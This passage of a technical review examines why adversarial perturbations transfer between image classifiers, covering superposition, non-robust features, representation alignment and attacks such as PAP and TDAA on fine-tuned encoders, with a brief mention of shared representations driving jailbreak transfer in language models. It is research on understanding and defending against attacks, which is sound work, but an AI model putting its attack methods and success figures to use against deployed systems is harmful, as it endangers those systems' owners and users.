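A more detailed explanation of transfer between seeds depends on how a network represents features. Many researchers think that it represents a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's output values. A layer with 512 outputs has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if some of the directions are not at right angles, which is called superposition. For example, the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 values.

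Features in superposition can interfere with each other. When one feature becomes active, it also changes the readings for features whose directions aren't at right angles to its own. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that adversarial perturbations can exploit this interference, and that they transfer between networks with the same pattern of interference.

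A hypothetical network receives some amount of evidence for each of three classes and should pick the class with the most. It has only two internal values. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so class 3 has to share the same two dimensions. Network A gives class 3 the direction (0.7, −0.7), while network B, trained from another seed, gives it (−0.7, 0.7). Each network computes its internal values by multiplying each class's direction by the evidence for that class and adding the results. It then scores each class by taking the dot product of the internal values and that class's direction.

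| Network | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 | Internal values | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.53, −0.11 | Class 2 |
| A | 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.51, 0.39 | 0.51, 0.39, 0.08 | Class 1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.23, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.67, 0.31 | Class 2 |
| B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.09, 0.81 | 0.09, 0.81, 0.50 | Class 2 |

The perturbation adds 0.2 to the evidence for class 3 and changes nothing else. Class 2 still has twice as much evidence as any other class, but network A now outputs class 1, because in that network evidence for class 3 also raises the score for class 1 and lowers the score for class 2. In network B, evidence for class 3 has the opposite effect on those two scores, so the same perturbation increases the correct class's lead over class 1.

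Stevinson and colleagues prove two propositions about linear networks of this kind. The first gives the best perturbation of a fixed Euclidean length for raising the score of class k relative to class j:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The columns of W_e are the directions in which the input changes the network's internal values, and w_j and w_k are the directions in those values that determine the scores of classes j and k. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by (w_k − w_j)ᵀW_e δ. For a δ of fixed length, this change is largest when δ points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

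For an attack from class 2 to class 1, the formula gives (1, −1, 1.4) in network A and (1, −1, −1.4) in network B. In both, the entry largest in magnitude belongs to class 3, which is neither the original class nor the target. The dot product of the two perturbations is 1 + 1 − 1.96 = 0.04, so they are nearly perpendicular, and the best attack on A barely changes the gap between classes 1 and 2 in B.

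The second proposition concerns two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation or reflection Q. If W_e′ = QW_e and w_c′ = Qw_c for every class c, then

W_e′ᵀ(w_k′ − w_j′) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The best perturbations are identical even if every single weight is different, much as with the reordered channels of a ResNet-18.

The proposition is a limited result because two linear networks related in this way give the same scores for every input, so we should expect their best attacks to match. The more important question is whether training from different seeds produces networks related in this way.

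### From 5% to 98%

Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer between toy networks with different seeds depended on the training data. Their networks did the same kind of task as in the example, with evidence for each class as input and too few internal values to keep the classes apart. They trained ten networks from different seeds on each of three kinds of data and compared all 45 pairs within each kind.

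- In the first kind, the inputs were independent of one another.
- In the second, inputs came in pairs from two different classes, and whenever one was active, so was its partner.
- In the third, the classes formed a ring, and classes close together on the ring tended to be active at the same time.

The table gives the transfer rate for each kind of data and a correlation that measures how closely the angles between classes match in two networks. The correlations are for networks with six classes and two internal values.

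| Training data | Agreement on angles | Transfer between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired inputs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The proposed reason is that training favors arrangements with less harmful interference between features. Two features that are often active together can interfere often, so the network performs better when it arranges them to interfere less. When the inputs are independent, all arrangements work equally well, and the seed determines which one the network learns. The ring restricts the arrangement so much that nearly every seed produces the same order of classes.

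The 98% average had a standard deviation of 11 points, which suggests that one or two of the 45 pairs did much worse than the rest. Pairing had a weaker effect on larger toy networks. With 90 classes and 30 internal values, it raised the agreement on angles only from 0.17 to 0.25, so the 33% figure may not hold for networks of that size.

Other tests support the view that interference caused the errors. In a network with as many internal values as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change its inputs.

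### Consistent angles in vision transformers

Real image classifiers also end up similar across seeds, at least in how they arrange their classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch with a narrow layer just before the class scores, using five seeds for each width of that layer. On CIFAR-10, the angles between classes had a correlation of 0.99 across seeds when the narrow layer had two values and 0.80 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was about 0.9 at every width. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together.

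These figures describe the arrangement of classes, not transfer rates. The arrangement also matters less to attacks when the narrow layer has more values. Stevinson and colleagues compared a perturbation's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the angles. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two values in the narrow layer but only 0.16 with ten. Two networks might therefore have very similar angles but different weak directions, which come from earlier layers.

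Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, restored the effect in transformers without a narrow layer. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay is therefore another part of the training recipe that could change how well perturbations transfer, even if the data stay the same.

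### What this suggests for pretraining

If the toy result extends to real networks, two networks trained from different seeds could be vulnerable to the same perturbation when they share pretraining data, but might not be when their pretraining data differ. ImageNet has many breeds of dog and SVHN has only digits, so networks trained on them have to represent different features and keep different ones separate. If so, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet from a new seed should respond to V1-fitted noise much as the original does, while one pretrained on CIFAR-100 could respond quite differently.

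This is an extrapolation. The rise from 5% to 98% comes from a toy network, and the study didn't vary pretraining sets. Both networks in each pair also learned from the same kind of data. A closer analogy to changing the pretraining data would be to compute perturbations on a network trained on the ring and test them on one trained on paired inputs, which would take little compute. A low transfer rate between the two kinds of network would support the extrapolation, provided that perturbations transfer well within each kind.

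In the same study, however, Stevinson and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with the narrow layer added, after pretraining on ImageNet and a larger collection of 14 million images. The order of the classes then varied randomly from one seed to the next. They think this is because accuracy was close to 100%. If a network never confuses cats with dogs, nothing in training favors a particular position for one relative to the other, so their positions depend on the seed.

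Networks that share pretraining thus don't necessarily arrange the new classes in the same way. They may still share weaknesses, because they all started fine-tuning with the same early layers, and a perturbation that works through those layers could transfer regardless of how the classes are arranged at the end. Stevinson and colleagues measured only the angles in this test.

### Non-robust features

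The main rival explanation attributes the shared weakness to the images themselves. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the class. Networks trained from different seeds learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns fools them all.

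In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The label y is +1 or −1, E is the average over the data, and Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use.

useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that relationship. For example, a faint texture might have the value 0.5 on a typical cat photograph (y = +1) and −0.5 on a typical dog photograph (y = −1), and an attacker might be able to shift it by 0.8. On ordinary images the texture is useful, because the average of its value times the label is ρ = 0.5. Under attack that average drops to −0.3, so the texture now predicts the wrong animal.

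The best-known evidence comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. A new network trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed replacement, such as "dog" for all cats. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that are also present in real images of the new classes.

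"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested the link to transfer by training five architectures on the version of its dataset with fixed replacement labels, using perturbations from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those perturbations were also the ones the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. This fits the idea that models share features, but five architectures is a small sample, and the experiment varied the architecture instead of the seed.

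*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a method for constructing perturbations that don't transfer between models, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. So some perturbations exploit quirks of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and take it as support for their account of the perturbations that transfer.

How a network was pretrained may also matter, even if the images are the same. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for instance by contrastive learning or by filling in hidden parts of an image. If so, perturbations might transfer poorly between a network pretrained on ImageNet with labels and one pretrained on the same images without them.

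### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that perturbations transfer well between seeds when the data are the same and less well when the data differ, so the cross-weight test can't distinguish them. The experiment with wrong labels can't distinguish them either. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that a perturbation works by activating combinations of features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn something useful from those combinations because the features are real.

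The toy network shows that vulnerability can arise without non-robust features in the data. Every input is genuine evidence for its own class, and the adversarial examples disappeared once the network had enough internal values. It is less clear whether this holds for photographs. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in ResNet-18s trained to resist attacks, but they could not change the amount of superposition directly to test whether it affected robustness.

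An experiment on real images could vary the width of the layer before the class scores while keeping the training set, and therefore the faint patterns in the photographs, the same. If transfer between seeds rose and fell with the agreement on angles, that would favour superposition, although a narrower network might also learn different patterns.

The opposite manipulation would keep each pattern as predictive of its class as before and change only which patterns occur together. Each feature would remain just as useful by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, so transfer should hardly change, whereas under the interference explanation it should change a lot, as in the change from 5% to 98%. A perturbation that transfers reliably between seeds but from which a new network learns nothing would also count against the non-robust features explanation, which holds that the perturbations that transfer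 are the ones that carry real information about the class.

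## Perturbations of inputs and of internal representations

The perturbations discussed so far all change pixels, but an experimenter can also change a layer's representation of an image, which is the list of values the layer computes from that image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that perturbations of the input can transfer between models, but that perturbations of a representation transfer only if the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

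Wang and colleagues computed their V1-fitted noise through one network's pretrained layers. If this noise behaves even partly like a perturbation of that network's representation, it should work less well on networks with other weights.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Gupta and colleagues start with a simple case. Network A computes a representation φ(x) of an image x, a list of H numbers, and combines them into one score using a list of weights w:

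A(x) = w · φ(x)

Network B has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and the weights Qᵀw. The matrix cancels out, so B gives every image the same score as A:

B(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

This also holds for a perturbed image x + δ, so a perturbation of the input has exactly the same effect on both networks.

Now leave the image alone and add a perturbation d to the representation:

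A: w · (φ(x) + d) = w · φ(x) + w · d

B: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + d) = w · φ(x) + w · Qd

The score changes by w · d in A and by w · Qd in B. The two changes can be equal by chance for a particular d, but they are equal for every d only if Qᵀw = w, meaning both networks have the same final weights.

A perturbation added to one model's internal representation can fail to transfer to another model even if the two differ only in the order of two channels. Suppose model A has the weights (2, −1), and model B stores the same two features in the opposite order, so its weights are (−1, 2). Adding (0.2, −0.1) to the representation raises A's score by 0.5 but lowers B's by 0.4. A pixel perturbation that changes A's features by (0.2, −0.1) changes B's by (−0.1, 0.2), which raises both scores by 0.5.

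As with the rotated networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the result for inputs is almost true by definition, because the networks compute the same function. Real networks compute only similar functions, but Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together, which helps explain why input perturbations often still transfer. The result for representations is more informative, because it shows that networks can behave identically and still have incompatible internal representations.

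### The transfer ratio

Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio R as the change in the target's score divided by the change in the surrogate's. If d can have a Euclidean length of at most ε, it raises A's score most when it points in the direction of w, so d = εw/‖w‖. The ratio is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

A value of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. A negative value means the perturbation moves the target's score in the opposite direction from the one intended.

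To find typical values, they let Q be a random rotation or reflection, with all of them equally likely. Qw then points in a random direction, and R is the cosine of its angle with w. This gives

average of R = 0

variance of R = 1/H

average of |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

probability that |R| ≥ t is at most 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With H = 512, as in the final layer of a ResNet-18, the average size of R is √(2/(512π)), or about 0.035. A perturbation that raises the surrogate's score by 10 points would typically change the target's score by about 0.35 points, and half the time it would lower it.

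| Dimensions H | Average size of R | Upper limit on the chance that R is at least 0.5 in size |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 128 | 0.07 | 1 in 4 million |
| 512 | 0.035 | 4 in 10²⁸ |

Average transfer is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension H, so it halves when H is four times as large, while the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially. Gupta and colleagues blur this difference when they write that the "magnitude of harm falls exponentially", because the average does not fall exponentially under their own formula.

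The calculation depends on Q being a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths. Other invertible matrices can make R larger than 1. For example, if B's representation is half as large as A's and its weights are twice as large, the same d has twice the effect on B.

There is some evidence that the internal representations of trained networks differ roughly by a rotation. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), distances between examples usually match across networks, apart from an overall scale factor. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes an experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Joining the first half of one autoencoder to the second half of another with a different seed produced the wrong images. The reconstructions were almost perfect when both halves represented each image by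 its relation to a shared set of reference examples, a description that rotation doesn't change.

The match is only approximate. *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023) compared networks from five seeds and found that no single type of transformation explained all the differences between their representations. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds shared only about ten of the 64 dimensions in the layer before the class scores. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

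### Ten ResNet-18s with different seeds

Gupta and colleagues tested their hypothesis on ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed and had about 95% accuracy each on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images from one class and computed a single perturbation to make a network assign them all to a particular wrong class. They added it either to the images or to the values at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. A perturbation counted as successful only if the network chose that wrong class.

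Input perturbations worked about as well on the targets as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Perturbations at inner layers also worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on the targets, although those at layer 1 occasionally transferred moderately well.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations haven't diverged as much by layer 1. Another possible reason is that the networks still share the image's layout. Channel 5 may detect different things in two networks, but the top-left value in any channel still describes the top left of the image.

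Computing the perturbation on three, five or seven networks at once didn't improve transfer, which is what the random-rotation model predicts. Seven random directions in 512 dimensions are almost at right angles, so their average has a cosine of about 1/√7, or 0.38, with each of them. A perturbation in that average direction can still work on all seven surrogates if it is large enough, but its expected effect on an eighth network is zero. If the networks shared a substantial weak direction, averaging over seven of them should have helped find it.

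The size of the perturbations makes the comparison between inputs and inner layers less clear. The maximum change to any value ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest would have let the perturbation replace the image entirely. A perturbation that strong could contain recognisable parts of the wrong class, which any good classifier would respond to. However, Ravikumar and colleagues found that input perturbations made with PGD can also transfer between seeds at 8/255, using the same architecture and dataset.

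In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues report that representation perturbations also failed to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger dataset.

### Measuring alignment

Two common measures of alignment can give opposite results for the same pair of networks. One is the average cosine between their representations of the same input. It compares the representations value by value, so reordering one network's channels changes the cosine.

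The other is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. It asks whether two networks agree about which images are similar. Let each row of X be one network's representation of an image, and each row of Y the other network's representation of the same image. After subtracting the average of each column,

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

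Each entry of K is the dot product of two images' representations in one network, and L contains the corresponding dot products for the other network. The trace tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 if K and L are proportional.

In the example with swapped channels, an image with the representation (1, 0) in A has (0, 1) in B, so the cosine between the two is 0. CKA is 1, because the swap, like any rotation, leaves the dot products between the representations of different images unchanged. Representation perturbations can therefore fail completely to transfer between models even when their CKA is 1.

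Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations but not all invertible linear transformations. They prove that a measure that ignored all of them couldn't distinguish one representation from another when a layer has at least as many values as there are test images. In networks with different seeds, CKA matched each layer to its counterpart 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best of the established alternatives.

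Gupta and colleagues used both measures on language models. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Every pair of these models had an average cosine above 0.9, and representation perturbations computed on one model often worked just as well on others. Independently developed models had average cosines below 0.05, and representation perturbations rarely transferred between them.

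CKA separated the two groups less clearly. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones. High scores for independent models could mean that they differ mainly by a rotation. They could also be an artefact, because Gupta and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the averages. If every representation contains the same large offset, all the entries of K are nearly equal, as are those of L, and CKA is close to 1 whatever the models have learned.

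The high cosines may not have caused the transfer between checkpoints, since models fine-tuned from the same original have almost everything else in common. One could test this by reordering the channels of one checkpoint and rearranging its weights to compensate. The model would behave exactly as before, but its cosine with the others would drop. If alignment is the cause, representation perturbations should then stop transferring. Gupta and colleagues mention random reordering as a possible defence but didn't test it. In their original paper they describe alignment only as one sufficient condition for transfer, but in the later version they call it "the deciding mechanism".

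*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* provides some causal evidence, reporting that making language models' representations more similar made the models more likely to share vulnerabilities.

It is less clear whether CKA can predict the transfer of pixel perturbations. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many convolutional networks and predicted transfer rates well for only some attacks. The results also varied with the subset of data used. Similarity between networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which left little variation to base predictions on.

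CKA can also be misleading when networks perform equally well. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that moving a single image's representation far from the rest can bring CKA close to zero, even if the move does not change the later layers' output.

### Pixel noise computed through pretrained layers

Gupta and colleagues didn't study unlearnable examples, so applying their result to the V1-fitted noise extends their work. The noise changes pixels, which should favour transfer, but its maker chose those changes using one network's representation. The distinction between input and representation perturbations is not always sharp. Gupta and colleagues explain the poor transfer of image perturbations between vision-language models by treating them as representation perturbations, because each model converts images into its own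 internal vectors.

A perturbation can fail to transfer to a trained target only if the surrogate's representation led the perturbation's maker to pixel changes that affect the target's output less. A different arrangement of the same features in the target can't cause the failure, even if the maker was aiming at one particular channel.

Fine-tuning complicates this because it replaces the final layer. Suppose two pretrained networks, A and B, give identical ImageNet scores, but the noise pattern produces a signal three times as strong in B's representation as in A's. B's original final layer compensates with smaller weights, and fine-tuning removes that compensation.

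In the simple model of a pretrained network's head start, real content and noise contribute to the new score in the ratio r² to s². If r = 2 for both networks, content supplies 80% of the score in network A, where s = 1, but only 31% in network B, where s = 3. The same noise would therefore protect much better against B, even though the two networks were functionally identical before fine-tuning.

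A rotation wouldn't have this effect in a linear model because, as Kornblith and colleagues note, rotating the inputs doesn't change how gradient descent proceeds. Rescaling individual features does change it. An unlearnable example could therefore depend on how a network represents its features as well as on the function it computes, while an ordinary adversarial perturbation depends only on the function.

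The closest existing experiment used pixel perturbations with an explicit goal for the representation. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, perturbed an image y until a ResNet-50 represented it much like a different image x:

minimise ‖F(x) − F(y + δ)‖₂ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Here F is the representation just before the class scores. They did this for 9,900 pairs of images and measured the cosine between F(x) and F(y + δ) in other networks, using each network's own F. They also tried "slightly robust" surrogates, trained to resist very small adversarial perturbations.

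The table includes a separate test of perturbations aimed at a particular wrong class instead of a representation. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions.

| Target | Cosine, standard surrogate | Cosine, slightly robust surrogate | Chosen wrong class, standard surrogate | Chosen wrong class, slightly robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 40.0% | 78.8% |
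| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 15.3% | 64.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 77.9% | 84.0% |
| Vision transformer | 0.066 | 0.195 | 3.9% | 33.4% |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.4% | 11.2% |

Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks have few features in common, while slightly robust networks share features with all the targets. The increases in cosine similarity support this better than the values do, because the table has no baseline for unrelated images. A baseline matters because CLIP had a cosine similarity of 0.529 with the standard surrogate but almost never predicted the intended wrong class. The targets also differed from the surrogate in architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how much a new seed alone would reduce transfer.

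Basing the objective on one network's internal representation can also help perturbations transfer. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that perturbing pixels to change an inner layer's features beat competition-winning methods by more than 30% on measures of targeted attacks, and that the choice of layer was important. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* notes that researchers usually test transfer between models trained on the same benchmark dataset, which has probably made estimates too optimistic. The V1-fitted noise did not have the advantage of shared training data on the CIFAR-100 target.

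A pixel perturbation may not need to produce the same internal response in both networks to transfer. In *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021), perturbations computed on a VGG-16 fooled three other models while activating different representations in them. The BAIT noise of Li and colleagues also suggests that alignment isn't strictly necessary, since on CIFAR-100 it worked nearly as well from a random surrogate as from one with matching weights.

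Two experiments could test the extension directly. In the simpler one, an experimenter would make two altered copies of the V1 network that compute the same function as the original. One copy would have its channels reordered. The other would have some of block 2's output channels scaled up and the block 3 weights that receive them scaled down to compensate. The experimenter would then fine-tune all three networks on images with V1-fitted noise, keeping blocks 1 and 2 frozen.

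The reordered copy should reach about 28% accuracy, like the original, and any difference would roughly indicate how much accuracy varies by chance between runs. If the rescaled copy reached 45%, the noise would depend on the parameter values themselves. If it stayed near 28%, the higher accuracy on other weights would more likely come from differences in what the networks compute.

The other experiment would test whether the noise affects different networks in the same way. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) describes how to estimate the rotation that best maps one network's representations onto another's. An experimenter could estimate this rotation from clean images, apply it to the shift that the noise causes in the V1 network, and compare the result with the shift in the new target.

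If the clean representations matched well but the shifts didn't, the noise would depend on something peculiar to the V1 network. If the shifts matched too and the target still learned from the protected images, the target would probably be more robust in general. Including targets pretrained with the V1 recipe from new seeds would show how much of any mismatch comes from the seed alone.

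## Perturbations computed on a public model and tested on its fine-tuned versions

An adversarial perturbation computed on a public pretrained network often still works after someone fine-tunes that network for a new task. The best attacks cause errors on more than 90% of images even when fine-tuning updates every layer. There are fewer tests on networks with a different pretraining history, and they suggest that much of the effect can carry over, but very unevenly.

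The usual target starts as a downloaded encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Its owner adds a final layer for their own classes and trains it on their own images. An attacker can download the same encoder but doesn't know the new task or the final layer. These targets train on clean images and receive perturbed ones only afterwards, unlike the targets of the V1-fitted noise.

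### Why shared ancestry helps

Suppose the owner freezes the encoder g and trains only a classifier h on top of it. If a perturbation δ gives an image x the same features as another image z, then

g(x + δ) = g(z), so h(g(x + δ)) = h(g(z))

This holds for every possible h, so the attacker doesn't need to know the new classes. If z is a photograph of a horse, the classifier gives x + δ the same answer it gives the photograph. In practice the two sets of features are only similar, so some classifiers may label the two images differently.

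*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes a looser link for networks whose encoder has also been trained during fine-tuning, in which each output of the fine-tuned network is roughly a weighted sum of the pretrained network's outputs. With a frozen ResNet-18 encoder, this nearly always holds. The pretrained network computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 features, so one can normally recover the features from the scores, and the new classifier only takes weighted sums of those features. When the encoder is trained too, the approximation gets worse as the features change.

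Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* that these attacks succeed because the encoder's weights stay stable during fine-tuning, which makes the test nearly white-box. Their experiments suggest that the exact weights matter less than this implies. When they removed 60% of an encoder's weights, the attacks became only slightly less effective, although accuracy on clean images fell by nearly 30%. They also trained student networks to imitate the pretrained encoders, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. The first result is the weaker evidence, because a damaged network may be easier to fool.

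### Four attacks on fine-tuned networks

*Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) introduces PAP, a method that computes one perturbation for all images, chosen to make the model's early layers respond as strongly as possible. Frozen early layers offer little protection against noise designed this way, though they may filter out much of the noise in unlearnable examples.

Later attacks targeted deeper layers. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which also uses one perturbation for all images. It pushes the encoder's final features away from those of the clean image and changes the image's fine detail. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate perturbation for each image and targets whichever layers are most vulnerable. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and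 colleagues, 2026) introduced TDAA, the most recent of the four attacks. TDAA makes the final features match those of a chosen image, and an attempt counts as successful only if the target model assigns the perturbed image to the chosen image's class.

| Attack | Features it changes | Layers the target trained | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | Early layers | All | 23% to 95% errors |
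| AdvEncoder | Final features and fine detail | New final layer only | 67% to 83% success |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | Most vulnerable layers | All | 88% to 96% errors |
| TDAA | Final features, matched to a chosen image | All | 71% to 100% given the chosen class |

The last column mixes different measures, networks and datasets, so it can't be used to rank the attacks. The PAP figures come from tests by Zheng and colleagues, and the AdvEncoder figures are averages for encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Zhou, Hu and colleagues also fully fine-tuned one type of encoder and report that AdvEncoder still worked well.

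Zhou, Li and colleagues directly compared the two universal attacks, PAP and AdvEncoder, on networks they had trained to resist perturbations. PAP did best overall when the attacker used the encoder's own pretraining images, and AdvEncoder did best when the attacker used other images.

### The same ancestor, different weak layers

Zheng and colleagues give the clearest comparison under full fine-tuning. They took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet in three ways and fine-tuned each on ten datasets. MAE trains a model to fill in hidden parts of images, DINO trains it without labels to match altered views of the same image, and AugReg trains it with labels. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10/255.

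Their "attack success rate" is the share of all test images the target gets wrong, including those it would get wrong without the perturbation. The table therefore also lists the error rate on clean images, averaged over the same ten datasets.

| Pretraining | Errors on clean images | Errors with PAP | Errors with Downstream Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17.6% | 94.74% | 94.77% |
| AugReg | 13.4% | 34.39% | 96.44% |
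| DINO | 11.7% | 23.02% | 88.13% |

PAP greatly increases the errors of MAE networks but adds only about 11 points to those of DINO networks. The surrogate and target share their pretrained weights in every row, so shared weights alone don't guarantee transfer.

The likely reason is that the three kinds of pretraining leave different layers vulnerable. The most vulnerable of the 12 layers were 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg. The AugReg result is a little surprising if transfer depends on early layers that fine-tuning hardly changes, because the attack worked best through the last two layers and still survived full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues tuned every attack's settings and reported the best results, so an attacker who can't test against the target might do worse.

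A model can also remain vulnerable after it is fine-tuned for a different task. An MAE network fine-tuned to label every pixel of an image scored 48.13 on clean images, 17.45 when they were perturbed with PAP and 15.54 with the newer attack.

### How much fine-tuning weakens the attack

If perturbations transfer better when fine-tuning changes the encoder less, they should transfer better to models fine-tuned with LoRA or AdaptFormer, which keep the encoder's weights fixed and train small added modules, than to fully fine-tuned ones. Averaged over all three kinds of pretraining, the Downstream Transfer Attack caused error rates of 93.11% after full fine-tuning, 95.22% with LoRA and 95.32% with AdaptFormer.

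Nearly all of that small difference comes from DINO, where the error rate rose from 88.13% to 94.32% and 95.90%. For AugReg, it fell slightly. The most striking case was SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the DINO network's error rate under attack was 37.09% after full fine-tuning, 78.00% with LoRA and 90.28% with AdaptFormer. Reading digits presumably requires larger changes to features learned from photographs, and full fine-tuning allows them. However, the order was reversed for AugReg on SVHN, with 89.88% after full fine-tuning, 81.62% with LoRA and 76.88% with AdaptFormer, so how much fine-tuning can change the network can't be the only factor.

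PAP shows the expected pattern more clearly. Its average error rate was 50.72% after full fine-tuning, 63.22% with LoRA and 66.50% with AdaptFormer. A very strong attack may hide the effect of fine-tuning because it still succeeds even when fine-tuning weakens it.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the features that a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version computed at layer 8. The features were more similar for perturbed images than for clean ones, so fine-tuning had changed the network's response to clean images more than its response to the attack. Similarly, the Llama 3 checkpoints still had weaknesses in common after fine-tuning.

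Fine-tuning on perturbed images can remove the weakness. When the same researchers fine-tuned an AugReg network on CIFAR-10 with perturbed images from their own attack, it reached 87.75% accuracy under that attack. Pretraining an encoder to resist adversarial perturbations can also help. Networks fully fine-tuned from one such encoder had error rates below 30% under every attack in the researchers' comparison.

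The newest attack lost little effectiveness in most of its fine-tuning tests. Lei and colleagues took ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with various methods and fine-tuned them on STL-10, a photograph dataset with mostly the same classes. The table gives the share of perturbed images classified as the attacker's chosen class, for perturbations computed with CIFAR-10 images.

| Pretraining method | Encoder frozen | Encoder fine-tuned |
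|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100.00 | 99.96 |
| SimCLR | 100.00 | 99.95 |
| NNCLR | 99.80 | 97.71 |
| ReSSL | 98.93 | 70.65 |
| SwAV | 100.00 | 99.93 |
| VIbCReg | 100.00 | 100.00 |

They attribute the high rates to the encoder's weights hardly changing, but they didn't measure the change. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images and resembles CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning on it may change an encoder very little. The fine-tuning test also left out four of the ten encoders in their main experiment, including the three on which the attack had been weakest with frozen weights. On one of these, MoCo v3, the attack had produced the chosen class only 73.39% of the time.

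### Encoders with a different pretraining history

Lei and colleagues also tested their perturbations on encoders that don't descend from the surrogate, which is close to the comparison required for the cross-weight test. The targets had the same architecture and pretraining data (CIFAR-10), but each was trained with a different method. The averages in the table exclude the surrogate's success against itself, which Lei and colleagues include in their averages.

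| Surrogate's pretraining | Same encoder | Average of eight other encoders | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 100% | 80.6% | 19.59% | 99.87% |
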